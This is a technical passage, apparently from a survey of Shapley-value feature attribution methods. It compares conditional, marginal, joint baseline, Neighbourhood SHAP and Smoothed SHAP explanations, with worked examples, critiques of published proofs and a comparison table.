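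To test robustness, Yeh and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, with a deliberate bias by sex. They then retrained it to reverse the effect of sex on off-distribution points while keeping over 99% of its predictions for test rows. Sex lost most of its importance under the baseline and marginal versions, more than half under two estimates of the conditional version, and only a little under the joint baseline version.

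The conditional results are weaker evidence than they appear. For one of the two estimates, the researchers tampered with the surrogate network instead of the model, so an attacker would need control of the explanation software to do the same. The experiment also favors their own method because it changed the model only where the estimated density was low, and the joint baseline values used the same kind of density estimate to give those regions little weight.

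The methods were also tested on images by removing the most important pixels first and measuring the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. Joint baseline values did best on their own target, the output times the density (0.207, against 0.27 for the plain baseline and 0.348 for a conditional surrogate). The plain baseline did best on its target, the model's output alone (0.504, against 0.549 and 0.556 for the other two methods).

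The definition has no bandwidth, but it requires an estimate of the density. For the census and image data, Yeh and colleagues estimated it with a classifier that separates real inputs from hybrid points. Training the classifier on 50 classes of images took 74 seconds, compared with 50 minutes for the conditional surrogate.

Another test used a kernel with a bandwidth of 1. The model was $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, and the explained point (3, −3, 10) had an extreme value on an irrelevant third feature. Joint baseline values and plain baseline values both gave feature 3 little importance with only ten rows, so the density wasn't what helped. Conditional estimates from the same kernel gave feature 3 more importance than the relevant features at about 1,000 rows, but almost none above 10,000. This improvement is puzzling, because the outlier should keep most of the kernel's weight until the dataset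 has about 100 billion rows.

### Comparing a person with similar people

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, smooth on purpose. Their Neighbourhood SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the predictions for similar inputs, instead of from the overall mean. It averages over hybrid points, but gives more weight to rows that resemble the explained point on the *unknown* features:

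$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x^\ast_S,\, x^{(i)}_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^{(i)}_{\bar S} - x^\ast_{\bar S}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Neighbourhood SHAP's formula is easy to confuse with that of Aas and colleagues, which measures distance on the known features. If only age is known, Aas and colleagues look for drivers who are person A's age, while Neighbourhood SHAP looks for drivers with A's type of car and mileage.

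When no features are known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average output near the explained point, so the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and this local average. The shares approach marginal Shapley values as $\sigma$ grows, and they go to zero as $\sigma$ shrinks because the neighbours become identical to the explained point.

For a linear model with independent standard normal features, each feature's Neighbourhood SHAP share is its marginal share times $\sigma^2/(2+\sigma^2)$, so the relative shares don't change. Neighbourhood SHAP is useful when a feature's effect varies across the data. For example, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use a model that returns $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. On either side of zero, feature 1's marginal share doesn't depend on how far $x_1$ is from zero. Its Neighbourhood SHAP share shrinks as $x_1$ moves away from zero,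 because fewer similar inputs lie on the other side.

In a model of bike rentals, they explained the prediction for an unusually hot hour. Temperature's share was positive with marginal expectations but negative with conditional expectations estimated at small bandwidths. This fits the data, in which rentals rise with temperature overall (correlation 0.47) but not among similarly hot hours (−0.08). The second correlation is too weak to give much confidence in the negative sign, but it does suggest that extra heat stops attracting cyclists when it is already hot.

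Small bandwidths also keep hybrid points close to real data. One test on the COMPAS records used a model that predicts reoffending from race alone for realistic inputs and from an irrelevant column for all others. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the irrelevant column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP for ten people, and race got a larger relative share than under KernelSHAP.

When features are correlated, the formula above doesn't keep the properties of marginal values even for a small bandwidth, although Ghalebikesabi and colleagues say it does. Let $f = x_1$, with two standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8. At (1, 1), the share of feature 2, which the model doesn't use, approaches −40% of the total as $\sigma$ shrinks. This happens because the weights depend on both features when neither is known, but only on feature 1 once feature 2 is known, which changes the average of $x_1$. Their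 supplement also includes a version that weights each row by its distance on all the features, whatever is known. That version always gives an unused feature zero and seems preferable.

Neighbours are scarcest when few features are known, which is the reverse of the usual problem. Suppose there are 10,000 rows of ten independent standard normal features, and the explained point is at the centre. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and no features known, all the rows together have about 0.17 times the weight of one exact match. The local average that the explanation starts from is then very noisy.

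Trying another bandwidth requires no new model runs, since only the weights change. The researchers therefore suggest plotting the shares over a range of bandwidths. They also mention a rule of thumb for choosing $\sigma$, under which the closest 25% of rows get no more than 75% of the weight.

### Averaging the attributions themselves

Their second method, Smoothed SHAP, calculates ordinary Shapley values for many points and then averages those near the explained point:

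$$\hat\phi^{\text{smooth}}_j(x^\ast) = \frac{\sum_i d(x^{(i)}, x^\ast)\,\hat\phi_j(x^{(i)})}{\sum_i d(x^{(i)}, x^\ast)}, \qquad d(x, x^\ast) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x^\ast\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A smoothed attribution describes how features typically contribute to the model's predictions for inputs like this one. This is useful if the recorded values are uncertain. For example, a person's weight varies during the day and scales can be wrong, so an explanation for one exact weight may be too specific. Each feature can have its own bandwidth, close to zero for age and larger for weight.

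Averaging makes the attributions more stable. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues state that if the model's outputs are bounded, there is a constant $L$ such that

$$|\hat\phi^{\text{smooth}}_j(x) - \hat\phi^{\text{smooth}}_j(x_0)| \le L\,\lVert x - x_0\rVert$$

and that the upper limit on $L$ falls as the bandwidth grows. Their proof assumes that squared distances obey the triangle inequality, which is false. The result still holds for a finite dataset, because differentiating the weighted average gives

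$$L \le \frac{R\,\Delta}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $R$ is the gap between the largest and smallest attributions of feature $j$ in the data, and $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between two rows. Doubling the bandwidth cuts this limit to a quarter.

The cost is that the average may not describe the explained point. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues measure this lost information by the squared distance between the smoothed and true Shapley values, which has a systematic and a random part. They give large-sample approximations, not a strict bound. The random part shrinks with more rows or wider bandwidths. They print a systematic part that depends only on how sharply $\phi_j$ curves, but the Nadaraya–Watson estimator has another term. With one feature and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $h = \sigma/\sqrt2$, the systematic error is about

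$$h^2\left[\tfrac12\,\phi_j''(x^\ast) + \phi_j'(x^\ast)\,\frac{p'(x^\ast)}{p(x^\ast)}\right]$$

The second term is the same pull towards denser data that affects kernel estimates of $v(S)$. For $f = x$ with a standard normal feature, it shrinks every share by 20% at $h = 0.5$, although the curvature is zero.

Smoothing reduced attribution error in tests where one feature was measured imprecisely. Each test compared attributions calculated from blurred values of the feature with those for the true values. For bike rentals, smoothing cut the mean squared error by 1.4% when the daily average replaced hourly humidity, and by 2.2% when noise was added. For census records with ages sorted into broad groups, it cut the error by 19%. The humidity bandwidth was tuned on separate data, which requires some cases with accurate measurements.

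When there is no measurement error, smoothing can hide the answer a user wants. For one person in the census data, age had a positive share and education a negative one, but both signs flipped once the bandwidth exceeded 1. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues interpret the flip as a sign that the attributions are locally unstable. But it could also mean that the model treats this person differently from most similar people, which may be what the person wants to know.

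### Five explanations of one prediction

The table applies all these definitions to $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, at the point (1, −1), where the prediction is 1 and the mean is 0. The two deliberate smoothing methods use $\sigma = 1.41$. The joint baseline is (0, 0), and the density there is scaled to 1.

| Version | What the shares divide | Shares | Is there a bandwidth? |
|---|---|---|---|
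| Conditional | The gap from the mean, by what each value reveals | 3.2 and −2.2 | Only in kernel estimates |
| Marginal | The gap from the mean, by how the model uses each input | 2 and −1 | No |
| Joint baseline | Output times density, relative to the baseline | 0.38 and −0.37 | Only if a kernel estimates the density |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | The gap from the local average | 1.17 and −0.33 | Yes, as part of the question |
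| Smoothed SHAP | The average marginal attributions of nearby points | 0.33 and −0.17 | Yes, as part of the question |

The totals range from 0.01 to 1, so the sizes of the shares aren't comparable between versions. The bandwidths aren't comparable either, because the bandwidth in a conditional estimate is a source of error that should shrink as data accumulate, while in Neighbourhood SHAP it specifies which people count as similar, which data can't determine.

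Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two attribution methods is correct is usually the wrong question, and that studies should report the assumptions behind their attributions. For any method that smooths, these assumptions include the bandwidth and the features used to measure distance.
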